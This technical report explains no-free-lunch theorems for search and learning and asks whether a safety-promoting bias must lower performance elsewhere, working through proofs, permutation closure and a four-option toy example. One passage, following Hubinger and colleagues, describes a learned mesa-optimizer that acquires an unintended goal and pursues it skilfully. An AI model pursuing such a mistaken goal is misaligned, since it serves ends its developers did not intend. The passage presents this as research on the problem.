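# No-free-lunch theorems and whether making a learned system safer must cost it performance elsewhere

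## The question and the terms it uses

No-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about search and learning. Roughly, they show that all methods of searching for a good option perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, and that the same is true of methods for predicting new cases from old ones. The theorems bear on AI safety because engineers often make a learned system safer by building preferences into it, and the theorems seem to imply that a preference that improves performance on some problems must worsen it on others.

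The idea that performance is conserved began in the study of learning. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that positive performance in some learning situations must come with an equal degree of negative performance in others. He called generalization, a learner's success on cases it has not seen, "a zero-sum enterprise", and Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) took up the phrase in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*. Within a year of Schaffer's paper, Wolpert and Macready (1995) gave a matching result for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, which compared all algorithms that look for the highest or lowest value of a function. They chose the name because, on their account, an algorithm performs only as well as the knowledge of the problem that someone has put into it. The better-known journal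 version, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997), states that an algorithm which does well on one class of problems "necessarily pays for that with degraded performance" on the rest.

From that sentence it is a short way to a conclusion about safety:

1. Average performance over all problems is the same for every method.
2. A bias that makes a system safer improves its performance on some problems.
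3. The same bias must therefore lower its performance on others.

Parts of this argument have already been published. In *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) measure bias as the amount by which a search's chance of hitting a given target exceeds that of a blind random pick. They prove that these amounts add up to zero over all targets of the same size, and conclude that bias "encodes trade-offs". When each target is a single option, the result holds because probabilities add up to one, so raising the chance of one option lowers the total chance of the others. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state the premise for learning, which is that a learner that beats chance in some environments has to underperform in others.

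People also use the phrase "no free lunch" for claims that don't rest on the theorems. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, use it for an empirical conjecture about guardrails, the filters that block or alter a language model's harmful output. They hypothesize that any attempt to reduce the remaining risk will necessarily make the output less useful or the system harder to use, and they support this with tests of commercial filters, including one from their own company, Enkrypt AI. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, reports a similar argument about capability: some people have taken the theorems to show that fully general intelligence is impossible.

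### Search, scores and bias

In these theorems, a *search algorithm* is a rule that picks the next option to try based on the options already tried and their scores, and never tries the same option twice. For example, a person at a locked door with a ring of unfamiliar keys is doing a search in which the keys are the options. The *objective function*, or simply the problem, gives each option its score, such as 1 for a key that opens the door and 0 for a key that does not. It is written as a function f from a finite set X of options to a finite set Y of scores.

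Both restrictions are milder than they look. Wolpert and Macready point out that anything running on a digital computer has finite sets of options and scores. Many real programs return to options they have already tried, and Wolpert and Macready handle this by counting only distinct tries. They also use costs, where lower is better, while this report uses scores, where higher is better, but the difference doesn't affect the substance.

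A *performance measure* is any number computed only from the sequence of scores an algorithm has seen, such as the number of keys tried before the door opens or the best score in the first three tries. Wolpert and Macready explicitly exclude elapsed time. The definition also excludes damage done while trying an option unless the score records it, so a key that scratches the lock and a key that only fails to turn both score 0.

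*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner or searcher prefer some answers over others that fit its data equally well. In the classic definition from 1980, which Gordon and desJardins quote, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called it "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. The term is neutral. Every sunrise so far fits the rule that the sun rises daily, but also the rule that it rises daily until tomorrow and then stops. Ebtekar and colleagues use the sunrise to argue that logic alone does not connect seen cases with unseen ones, so anyone who expects the sun to rise tomorrow is relying on a bias. For search, Montañez and colleagues give the example of a shopper looking for good bananas. Taking ten at random is an unbiased search, while skipping the underripe and overripe ones is a biased search that will probably find better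 fruit.

A *safety-promoting bias* is an inductive bias that makes harmful behaviour less likely. If we know that one key on the ring sets off an alarm, trying that key last is a safety-promoting bias.

A small example illustrates these terms. It has four options, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each scores either 0 or 1. Each way of assigning the scores is a different problem, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible problems. Each problem's name lists the scores of 00, 01, 10 and 11 in that order, so 0001 is the problem in which only option 11 scores 1.

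| How many options score 1 | Problems |
|---|---|
| None | 0000 |
| One | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 |
| Two | 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 0011 |
| Three | 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111 |
| Four | 1111 |

Suppose option 11 is hazardous. A cautious search tries the options in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, and an incautious search tries them in the order 11, 00, 01, 10. Let performance be the number of tries up to and including the first score of 1, where fewer is better. On problem 0001, the cautious search needs four tries and the incautious search needs one. On problem 0010, the cautious search needs three and the incautious search needs four. Both searches follow a fixed order, which makes them the simplest kind of search algorithm. The definition also covers searches that choose the next option based on earlier scores, such as one that tries 00 first, then 01 if 00 scored 1 or 10 if it scored 0.

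Each of the same sixteen functions can also be treated as a learning problem, with the labels as inputs and the scores as correct answers. The learner sees the answers for some inputs and has to predict the rest.

### Two meanings of "system"

A safety measure may change a training process or a trained agent, and each can carry out its own search.

Training is a search through possible models. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the learning algorithm as looking for a hypothesis, meaning one particular neural network out of a large family, by adjusting the network's parameters to reduce its error on the data. The options are settings of the parameters, and the score is the fit to the data. After training, the resulting agent may also search through actions or plans, scored by how well they serve whatever goal the agent has.

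*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms "base optimizer" for the learning algorithm and "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that itself searches (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). Many trained networks are not mesa-optimizers. A network that classifies images results from a search but generally does not search itself. The same is true of a bottle cap, whose designer looked for a shape that would keep water in.

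A bias toward safety can be added during training or afterward. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that adds synthetic documents to the ordinary training data to improve what the paper calls the model's "alignment priors", the tendencies that later safety training starts from. In a trained agent, a planner might examine hazardous plans last. A guardrail of the kind Kumar and colleagues tested also acts after training, by rejecting outputs the model has already produced.

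The distinction between the base optimizer and the mesa-optimizer matters because, as Hubinger and colleagues warn, safety properties of the first may not carry over to the second. Their toy example is an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" fit the training data equally well, so the inductive bias of the training process determines which one the agent learns. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate skillfully to the wrong thing. A rule that makes the agent try dangerous corridors last would not correct its goal.

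The phrase "other distributions" also changes meaning. A distribution here gives the probability that each problem will come up. For a training process, the problems are things to learn, such as the true rule behind a set of labelled examples, while for a trained agent they are situations in which it has to act.

### Three readings of the cost

A driving example in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua shows how much the choice of distribution can matter. Two hypothetical models learn to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts drivers' paths on wide roads more accurately, and model B handles rare hazards better. Over ordinary traffic, where hazards are rare, A may get the better average score, although it is "catastrophically worse" by the standard of safe driving. On a set of situations containing only hazards, B scores better. One could equally well say that B's safety lowers its performance in ordinary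 traffic or that A's accuracy on wide roads lowers its performance on hazards. So the claim that a safety-promoting bias must reduce performance on other distributions needs clarifying before anyone tries to prove or refute it, and it has at least three readings.

On the *existence reading*, there is some distribution on which the biased system does worse than the system without the bias. For the cautious search above, one such distribution puts all its weight on problem 0001. This is a modest claim, because the distribution may be one that nobody will ever encounter. AISafety.info notes that the cases on which a good predictor loses may be fully random sequences or sequences designed to trick it.

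On the *average reading*, the biased system has worse average performance across all problems, with each counted equally (a weight of one sixteenth each in the toy problem). This differs from losing on more problems than it wins, because the average also depends on the size of each win and loss. In the abstract of their 1995 report, Wolpert and Macready wrote that if one algorithm outperforms another on some functions then, "loosely speaking", the other outperforms it on exactly as many. Later in the report, they allow that one algorithm may win by a large margin on a few functions while the other wins slightly on many more. In the toy problem, for example, the cautious search beats the incautious one on seven problems, loses on four and ties on five, but each of its wins is by a single try, while its worst loss, on 0001, is by three.

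On the *deployment reading*, the biased system does worse on the distributions it will be used on, where a developer or user would notice the loss. Rao and colleagues distinguished this from the average reading in 1995, when they objected that Schaffer had added up performance over all the concepts a learner might face "without regard to the probability with which each concept occurs". They proposed weighting each concept by that probability. Whether the cautious search loses in this sense depends on how often problems like 0001 turn up, which neither the list of sixteen problems nor the definition of the search specifies. The *alignment tax* is also meant to measure this kind of loss. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's score on a general evaluation suite after safety training, and the tasks in such a suite are chosen to stand in for real use.

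## What Wolpert and Macready proved about search

The 1997 theorem concerns the average reading, in which every problem counts equally. Wolpert and Macready proved that, over all possible problems, hill climbing and hill descending do equally well on average at finding the highest value of a function. Hill climbing moves from the current option to a better neighbour, while hill descending moves to a worse one. Most people would expect climbing to do better on average, even if descending sometimes succeeds by luck, and Wolpert and Macready introduce the theorem with this expectation.

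### The theorem

Let a and b be any two search algorithms, m the number of tries, and s a particular sequence of m scores, such as 0 followed by 1. Write P(s | f, m, a) for the probability that algorithm a produces the sequence s in its first m tries on problem f. Then, with each sum running over all problems f:

Σ P(s | f, m, a) = Σ P(s | f, m, b)

The probability of seeing a given sequence of scores s, summed over all problems, is the same for every algorithm. Dividing that sum by the number of problems gives the probability of seeing s when every problem is equally likely.

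An algorithm that makes no random choices always produces the same scores on the same problem, so P(s | f, m, a) is either 1 or 0. The sum therefore counts the problems on which the algorithm produces s. With n options and k possible scores, there are kⁿ problems, and the count is kⁿ⁻ᵐ for every algorithm.

A performance measure depends only on the sequence of scores, so the result also holds for performance. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* states that, for any level of performance, every algorithm reaches exactly that level on the same number of problems. This is stronger than equal averages, because the median and spread of the results must also be equal. It also means that for any problem on which algorithm a does well, there is some problem on which algorithm b does exactly as well.

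### Why it holds

The proof relies on the fact that, when every problem is equally likely, the scores already seen carry no information about the scores not yet seen. Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction on the number of tries, but a simple counting argument also works.

An algorithm has no scores to guide its first try, so it always starts with the same option. Each possible score for that option occurs on one in k of the problems, or kⁿ⁻¹ problems. Suppose the score is 0. Among the kⁿ⁻¹ problems that remain, the other options take every possible combination of scores. The algorithm may use the 0 to choose its next option, but whichever one it picks, one in k of the remaining problems gives that option a 0, one in k gives it a 1, and so on. Each sequence of two scores therefore occurs on kⁿ⁻² problems. Every further try divides the number by k again, so each sequence of m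 scores occurs on kⁿ⁻ᵐ problems, regardless of which options the algorithm picked or why.

The count needs two assumptions. The algorithm must not repeat itself, since a second look at the same option would return a score it already knows. And all problems must count equally. If problems in which neighbouring options have similar scores counted for more, a high score would be evidence of another high score next door, and hill climbing could exploit it. (Equal weights for all problems are more than the theorem strictly needs, as Wolpert and Macready already noted.)

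The theorem also covers algorithms that make random choices. Running one is equivalent to picking a deterministic algorithm at random, and since all deterministic algorithms have the same average performance over all possible problems, the randomized algorithm has that average too. Blind random search, which picks each untried option with equal probability, therefore does as well on average as any other algorithm.

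A companion theorem covers problems that change during the search. Averaged over all the ways the scores could change from one try to the next, every algorithm again performs equally well, at least from the second try onward. Algorithms can still differ under a single known pattern of change. For example, if the options are in a row and all the scores shift one place along at each step, an algorithm that moves with them keeps getting the same score, while other algorithms do not.

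### The four-option example

In the example with options 00, 01, 10 and 11, n is 4 and k is 2. After two tries, each of the four possible sequences of scores should occur on 2 × 2 = 4 of the 16 problems. We can check this in the table for three searches introduced earlier. The cautious search tries 00, then 01. The incautious search tries 11, then 00. The adaptive search tries 00, then 01 if the first score was 1 or 10 if it was 0.

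| Scores seen | Cautious search | Incautious search | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0011 | 0000, 0010, 0100, 0110 | 0000, 0001, 0100, 0101 |
| 0, 1 | 0100, 0101, 0110, 0111 | 1000, 1010, 1100, 1110 | 0010, 0011, 0110, 0111 |
| 1, 0 | 1000, 1001, 1010, 1011 | 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 | 1000, 1001, 1010, 1011 |
| 1, 1 | 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 | 1001, 1011, 1101, 1111 | 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 |

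A search fails to find a 1 in two tries only if both tries return 0. Each search fails this way on four of the 16 problems and finds a 1 on the other 12, but the searches fail on different problems. The cautious search misses the 1 in problem 0001, which the incautious search finds on its first try, and the incautious search misses the 1 in problem 0100. Reacting to the first score changes which problems the adaptive search fails on, but not how many.

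The same holds for every other search on these four options. There are 576 deterministic searches: four choices for the first option, three for the second after each of two possible scores, and two for the third after each of four possible pairs of scores (4 × 9 × 16). Of these, 24 follow a fixed order. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) compared those 24 on the same sixteen functions by how soon each reached the lowest score, and the results agreed with the theorem. When Sroka built new test sets by adding and subtracting the functions, some kinds of problem received more weight than others, and stable differences in rank appeared.

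The figure of 12 in 16 is one case of a general formula. Wolpert and Macready show that, averaged over all problems, the chance that all m tries fall short of a target is the fraction of possible scores below the target, raised to the power m. Half of the possible scores here are below 1, so the chance that two tries both fail is a quarter, which leaves 12 in 16 for success. If scores instead run from 1 to 100 and the target is anything above 90, the chance of missing it in ten tries is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. In 44 tries it is about 1%. These chances are the same for a sophisticated algorithm and for blind guessing, and they do not depend on the number of options, as long as there are at least as many options as tries.

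Most of the problems in this average are therefore easy. Their scores follow no pattern, good options are everywhere, and any search soon finds one. Wolpert and Macready propose the formula as a benchmark for real searches. They argue that if an algorithm's best score improves no faster than the formula predicts, its user can hardly claim that the algorithm suits the problem.

### A lead on some problems is a deficit on the rest

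Because the total is fixed, performance on one set of problems determines performance on all the others. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, puts this as an equation that holds for any set B of problems:

total performance on B = constant − total performance on all problems outside B

The constant depends on the performance measure but not on the algorithm or on B. If one algorithm outperforms another by some amount on B, it must underperform it by the same amount outside B.

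The comparison between the cautious search and the incautious one illustrates this. The cautious search wins on seven problems, saving seven tries in total. It loses on four, which add three tries on 0001, two on 0011, and one each on 0101 and 0111, also seven in total. All the wins are on problems where option 11 scores 0, and all the losses are on problems where it scores 1. If B is the set of problems where option 11 scores 0, the cautious search is seven tries ahead on B and seven behind on the rest.

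Wolpert and Macready conclude that any algorithm that beats random search on some class of problems must do worse than random search on the remaining ones. They add that good results on a few test problems are therefore weak evidence of how an algorithm will do on others, which was awkward for a field that often compared algorithms that way.

The corollary fixes the size of the total deficit but not how it is spread across problems. With 100 options, each scored 0 or 1, there are about 10³⁰ possible problems. Suppose an algorithm is a million tries ahead of its rival in total on a tiny fraction of them. If the matching deficit is spread evenly over the rest, it is less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a try per problem. The deficit could also fall entirely on a small number of problems, and the theorem does not determine which is the case.

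### How performance depends on the distribution

Wolpert and Macready did not believe that people meet all problems equally often. They write that the problems a practitioner faces will certainly not have a flat distribution, and Wolpert later stressed that the theorems in no way recommend assuming one. For the general case they give a formula. Let P(f) be the probability that problem f comes up. The probability that algorithm a produces the scores s in m tries is then

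P(s | m, a) = Σ P(s | f, m, a) × P(f)

where the sum again runs over all problems. This multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products, an operation known as the *inner product*. Each list has one entry per problem. The first depends only on the algorithm, and the second only on the world in which someone uses it.

We can work out expected performance in the same way. In the four-option example, the list for success within two tries has twelve 1s and four 0s for any deterministic search. Suppose we know that exactly one option scores 1, and that it is 00 with probability 40%, 01 with 30%, 10 with 20% and 11 with 10%. The cautious search tries 00 and 01, so it succeeds 70% of the time. The adaptive search succeeds 60% of the time and the incautious search 50%. If we reverse the probabilities, so that 11 is the most likely option and 00 the least, the cautious search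 drops to 30% and the adaptive search to 40%, while the incautious search stays at 50%.

The formula can also be read geometrically. A list of sixteen numbers gives the coordinates of an arrow in sixteen-dimensional space, and the inner product grows with the *projection* of one arrow onto the other, which is how far the first extends in the direction of the second. The uniform distribution's arrow points along the diagonal because all its coordinates are equal. The theorem means that the arrows of all algorithms have the same projection onto the diagonal. The arrows of deterministic algorithms also have equal length, so they lie on a cone around the diagonal. They point in different directions, and the best algorithm for a given distribution P is the one whose arrow extends furthest in the direction of P.

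Wolpert and Macready call such an algorithm "aligned" with the distribution. This geometric sense of the word is unrelated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A search for the most destructive computer virus is well aligned in the geometric sense if it finds it quickly.

Wolpert and Macready give the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Years of research have produced algorithms that suit the route problems researchers care about, although nobody has written down the distribution of those problems, P(f). They admit that the formula is hard to use directly, because it is often difficult even to name a plausible P(f), and harder still to derive the best algorithm from it.

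### Averaging over distributions

Wolpert and Macready argue that the structure of real problems does not by itself give a reason to choose one search algorithm over another. Somebody has to know what the structure is and choose an algorithm that reflects it, because knowledge that goes unused gives no more assurance of success than ignorance does. This is their answer to the objection that a result about all possible problems is irrelevant because real problems have structure.

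They support this with a second conservation result, which averages over all distributions P(f) instead of over all problems. Wolpert gives a short proof. When all distributions over problems get equal weight, by symmetry no problem has a higher average probability than any other, so the average distribution is uniform. Because performance is an inner product, averaging an algorithm's performance over many distributions gives the same number as computing its performance under their average. All algorithms perform equally under the uniform distribution, so they also perform equally when averaged over all distributions.

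The two distributions in the example above show the same effect on a small scale. Their average gives each option a 25% chance of being the one that scores 1. The cautious search succeeded 70% and 30% of the time, the adaptive search 60% and 40%, and the incautious search 50% both times, so each averages 50%. Someone who knew that one of the two distributions was the true one, but had no idea which, would have no reason to prefer any of the three searches.

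Wolpert and Macready conclude from this result that the uniform distribution is "typical" for the purpose of telling algorithms apart. Some algorithms still do better than others under almost any single distribution, as they did under both distributions in the example, but averaging over distributions leaves no way to tell which algorithms those are without some knowledge of the distribution. The result also assumes that every distribution has equal weight. Anyone with grounds for thinking that orderly problems are more common in the world than patternless ones can reject that weighting for the same reason they can reject the uniform distribution over problems.

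The search does not supply the missing knowledge by itself. Suppose two algorithms have each made some tries on the same problem, and we must choose which to continue. The sensible rule is to choose the one with the better score so far, and the opposite rule is to choose the other. Wolpert and Macready proved that, for any fixed problem, the two rules do equally well on average over all pairs of algorithms that could have produced the scores seen so far. Defending the sensible rule therefore requires an assumption about how the algorithms relate to the problem, and in 1997 they considered such assumptions poorly understood.

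### What lies outside the theorem

Wolpert and Macready don't count elapsed time as performance, so an algorithm that takes a second to choose its next option ranks equal to one that takes a year. They also exclude branch and bound, which rules out whole groups of options by examining partial solutions, because it uses information other than the scores of complete options.

The theorem applies only to searches that never repeat an option, and this restriction matters more than it seems. In the four-option example, a search that picks any of the four options at random each time has a one in four chance of repeating itself on its second try. Its average rate of success within two tries is 11 in 16, compared with 12 in 16 for a search that never repeats. Giving it a memory so that it avoids repeats raises its chance of success on fourteen of the sixteen problems and lowers it on none. This does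 not contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover the search without memory.

The theorem also fails when the measure of performance depends on more than the observed scores. Wolpert mentions co-evolution, in which candidates compete against each other, as a field where some algorithms are better on average. For example, a program may learn a game by playing against itself. The final player's quality depends partly on how it would do against opponents it has never met, and the results of its past games do not determine that.

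The theorem also doesn't cover unrecorded damage, like the scratched lock, because that damage depends on which options an algorithm tried. On all sixteen problems, the incautious search uses one of its first two tries on option 11, and the cautious search does not. Both searches find a 1 on 12 of the 16 problems, so if trying option 11 does such damage, the cautious search does better on average.

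## The exact condition for equal average performance

Wolpert and Macready's proof treats every problem as equally likely, but equal average performance requires only a symmetry between the options, meaning that relabelling them always turns a problem into an equally likely one. Several researchers worked out this exact condition in the early 2000s.

### Closure under permutation

Relabelling a problem's options reassigns the same scores among them. In the four-option example, swapping the labels 01 and 10 turns problem 1100 into 1010. A set of problems is *closed under permutation* if relabelling the options of any problem in the set, in any way, gives a problem that is also in the set.

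Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, illustrate this with the same sixteen problems, numbered f0 to f15. The set {f1, f2, f4, f8} contains the four problems in which exactly one option scores 1 (1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001). It is closed because relabelling the options only moves the 1, and the set includes every position the 1 can take. Adding f3 (1100) gives {f1, f2, f3, f4, f8}, which is not closed. Swapping options 01 and 10 turns f3 into f5 (1010), which is not in the set, and the other four problems with two 1s are also missing.

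Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001) proved the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem in *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length*. When all problems in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally well on average, by every performance measure, if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

On the closed toy set, every search has a one in four chance of finding the 1 on its first try. On the other toy set, the cautious search tries option 00 first and succeeds immediately on two of the five problems, 1000 and 1100. The incautious search tries 11 first and succeeds immediately only on 0001.

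Closure also determines how long a search takes on average. Over all the problems in which exactly n of the N options are good, every algorithm needs an average of (N + 1) / (n + 1) tries to find a good one, according to Igel and Toussaint. For example, someone with nine unfamiliar keys, one of which fits, needs five tries on average, whatever order they try them in.

### Unequal probabilities

The sharpened theorem still assumes that every problem in the set is equally likely. To drop that assumption, Igel and Toussaint sort the problems into blocks, with two problems in the same block if each score occurs equally often in both. In the four-option example, the blocks are the five rows of the table of sixteen problems sorted by their number of 1s. Relabelling can turn a problem into any other problem in its block but not into one outside it, so a closed set is a collection of whole blocks.

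A distribution is *block-uniform* if it gives equal probability to any two problems in the same block. Different blocks may have very different probabilities. Igel and Toussaint proved that, with each sum running over all problems f, the equation

Σ P(s | f, m, a) × P(f) = Σ P(s | f, m, b) × P(f)

holds for all algorithms a and b, all numbers of tries m and all sequences of scores s if and only if P is block-uniform.

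For example, suppose there is a 70% chance that exactly one option scores 1 and a 30% chance that exactly three do, and that the problems within each block are equally likely. This distribution is far from uniform, since eight of the sixteen problems never occur. Yet every search has the same 65% chance of finding a 1 within two tries, because it succeeds half the time when there is one 1 and always when there are three.

 

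Streeter independently derived the same condition in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result…* (2003). In *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (2009), Rowe, Vose and Wright trace both halves of the result to Schumacher's 2000 doctoral thesis, although they think he may not have noticed one of them.

### Why the condition is exact

The proof that block-uniformity is enough starts with a single block and a search that runs until it has tried every option. Rowe and colleagues show that two different problems never produce the same complete sequence of scores. The search always tries the same option first, and the same scores so far always lead it to the same next option, so two problems that produced the same sequence would agree on every option. Every ordering of the block's scores also occurs on some problem in the block, because we can build that problem by assigning each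 score in turn to the option the search tries next.

The table shows this for the block with one 1. After its first two tries, the adaptive search takes the remaining options in numerical order.

| Problem | Cautious search sees | Incautious search sees | Adaptive search sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0100 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 0010 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
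| 0001 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Each column contains the same four sequences in a different order. If the four problems are equally likely, so are the four sequences, and the searches have the same average performance on any measure. The same holds in every other block. Overall performance is the average across blocks, weighted by each block's probability, which does not depend on the algorithm.

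For the converse, suppose that a distribution is not block-uniform. Then some block contains two problems, f and g, with different probabilities. Igel and Toussaint construct two searches and a measure under which their expected performance differs. Search a tries the options in a fixed order. Search b applies the relabelling that turns f into g to that order, so it gets the same sequence of scores on g as a gets on f. The measure is 1 if a search's complete sequence of scores matches this sequence, and 0 otherwise. For a, the measure is 1 only on f, so the expected performance of a is the probability of f. For b, it is 1 only on g, so the expected performance of b is the probability of g.

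In the four-option example, suppose problem 1000 has probability 0.4 and problem 0010 has probability 0.2. Search a tries the options in the order 00, 01, 10, 11, and search b tries them in the order 10, 01, 00, 11. Search a produces the sequence 1, 0, 0, 0 only on problem 1000, and search b produces it only on problem 0010, so a scores 0.4 and b scores 0.2.

### How rare the condition is

Because closed sets are collections of whole blocks, we can count the closed sets by counting the blocks. With |X| options and |Y| possible scores, the number of blocks is the binomial coefficient C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|). In the four-option example this is C(5, 4) = 5. A closed set either includes or excludes each block, so there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty closed sets. The sixteen problems have 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 non-empty sets, so about 0.05% of them are closed. With eight options, the fraction falls to about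 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵.

Igel and Toussaint point out that a randomly drawn distribution is block-uniform with probability zero. A distribution over sixteen problems has fifteen free parameters, but a block-uniform one has only four, because it is determined by the probabilities of its five blocks, which must add up to one. Drawing a block-uniform distribution by chance is like picking a random point on a sheet of paper and landing exactly on a given line.

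But a random draw is a poor test of whether the theorem is relevant, because symmetry often comes from design or ignorance. A randomly drawn set of probabilities for the six faces of a die has zero probability of being exactly fair, yet manufacturers aim for fair dice, and a gambler who knows nothing about a die has no reason to favour any face. A person who cannot tell the keys on a ring apart has a block-uniform distribution over which key fits, no matter how rare such distributions are.

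Breaking the condition by chance also makes little difference to performance. Suppose there are 20 options, each scored 0 or 1, which gives about a million possible problems, and we toss a coin to decide whether each problem goes into our set. The set will almost certainly not be closed, but it will be a random sample of about half of all problems. If two searches begin with different pairs of options, their success rates within two tries will therefore typically differ by only about 0.06 percentage points.

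### Neighbouring options

Igel and Toussaint recognised that closed sets, though rare, might be the sets that people meet, and that their number grows rapidly with the number of options. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* (2003), they therefore assume that some pairs of options are neighbours and others are not, as with adjacent settings of a dial. Some relabelling always separates a pair of neighbours or brings two distant options together, so relabelling can usually break a rule about how scores may differ between neighbours.

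One such rule limits steepness, the difference in score between neighbouring options. Suppose the four options sit at the corners of a square, where two options are neighbours if their labels differ in one digit. One option scores 0, two score 1 and one scores 2. The twelve possible arrangements of these scores form a block, and every search needs 2.5 tries on average over that block to find the 2.

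If a 0 can't be next to a 2, only four arrangements remain, with the 0 and the 2 at opposite corners, and the set is no longer closed. Suppose the four are equally likely. A search that finds a 0 can then go straight to the 2 at the opposite corner, and a search that finds a 1 can skip the opposite corner, which must also score 1. This search needs 2 tries on average. A search that follows a fixed order still needs 2.5, and one that uses the same knowledge to delay finding the 2 needs 3.

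Another rule limits the number of peaks, where a peak is an option that scores higher than all its neighbours. (Igel and Toussaint minimize scores, so they count local minima.) When the options are strings of n binary digits and the scores are 0 or 1, the maximum number of peaks is 2ⁿ⁻¹. A chessboard pattern, which gives a 1 to every string with an even number of 1s and a 0 to the rest, reaches this maximum. In the four-option example, that pattern is 1001, with peaks at 00 and 11. If we allow at most one peak, we exclude 1001 but keep its relabelling 1100, so closure fails.

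These assumptions are mild. The neighbours need not be the obvious ones, and it is enough to limit a single component of the options, such as one dial among many. A distribution can also break the condition without ruling out the jagged problems entirely, for example by making 1001 slightly less likely than 1100. Igel and Toussaint believe that most real optimization problems have some structure of this kind, but they do not test this on data.

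### How much a broken condition changes

When the condition fails, some search may be better than another on average. Marshall and Hinton (2009) stress in *Beyond No Free Lunch* that this failure guarantees only that at least one pair of algorithms differs on at least one measure. Those algorithms may be ones that nobody uses, and the measure may be as odd as the one in the proof.

On the set {f1, f2, f3, f4, f8}, for example, the cautious search succeeds on two of the five problems on the first try, and the incautious search succeeds on one. Within two tries, however, each succeeds on three. The cautious search fails on 0010 and 0001, and the incautious search fails on 0100 and 0010.

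Whitley and Rowe (2008) studied such ties systematically in *Focused no free lunch theorems* and showed that particular algorithms can perform identically on a set that is not closed, especially when the number of tries is much smaller than the number of options. A set of only two problems, 0100 and 0001, can produce a tie. The cautious and incautious searches each find a 1 within two tries on one problem and miss it on the other. A search that tries 00 and 10 first misses it on both, so the tie holds only for some algorithms.

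Algorithms may still differ only slightly on a measure that people care about. Thomas English measured how far a distribution is from the nearest block-uniform one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. He proved that the distribution of complete score sequences a search produces is exactly as far from block-uniform as the distribution of problems, and that this distance is zero only when all algorithms have identically distributed results.

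The distance also limits how much the choice of search can matter. Suppose exactly one of the four options scores 1, and it is 00, 01, 10 or 11 with probability 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, as in an earlier example. The divergence is about 0.15 bits, and the best search succeeds within two tries 70% of the time, compared with 30% for the worst. If the probabilities are instead 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, the divergence is about 0.0006 bits, and the success rates are 51% and 49%. Both distributions break the condition, but the choice of search matters little under the second.

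In *No Free Lunch Theorems*, Igel makes the same point about size and adds that good results on one problem may not carry over to similar ones, as a weaker theorem by Droste, Jansen and Wegener shows. He also describes how to find the best search for a known distribution of problems, performance measure and number of tries. The method treats every possible record of options and scores as a state and works backwards from the final try, choosing at each state the option with the best expected result. Even when a better search is known to exist, this is rarely a practical way to find it, because with 100 options scored 0 or 1 there are already more than 10²² possible records of ten tries.

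### Repeated tries

Conservation can also fail because of the algorithm. In the four-option example, a search with no memory, which may return to options it has already tried, did slightly worse than searches that never repeat. Marshall and Hinton explain this by treating a return to option 00 as trying a fifth option that always has the same score as 00. There are 32 ways to score five options with 0 or 1, but only the 16 in which the duplicate matches the original can occur. Relabelling the options can give the duplicate and the original different scores, so the set of 16 is not closed under relabelling.

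They also prove that, for any distribution of problems, a randomly chosen search that never repeats is expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen one that does. This holds if the performance measure depends only on which scores a search has found and never falls when it finds more. They infer that if a repeating search beats plain enumeration on one set of problems, we should still expect it to lose on another set whose relation to the first is entirely unknown, though they concede that such complete ignorance is rare.

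The size of the handicap depends on the search. A blind search that makes 1,000 tries among a million options repeats an option about once every two runs, which hardly matters. Igel notes that searches that move in small steps can return to old options often, even in a huge space, because a step back may be as likely as a step forward. He suggests keeping a look-up table of past tries, which uses extra memory.

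Trying the same option again can also be useful if the scores are noisy. In a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, each option gives a random score around its own average, and a second try gives new information about that average. Wolpert and Macready note that conservation need not hold in such problems, because the theorem excludes repeats.

### Continuous options

The theorems assume a finite number of options, but many quantities, such as lengths and temperatures, vary continuously. Auger and Teytaud concluded in 2007 that the theorems fail for continuous options. Alabert, Caballero and colleagues found two exceptions in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (2014). In one, each option's score is drawn independently from the same distribution. In the other, all options have the same score.

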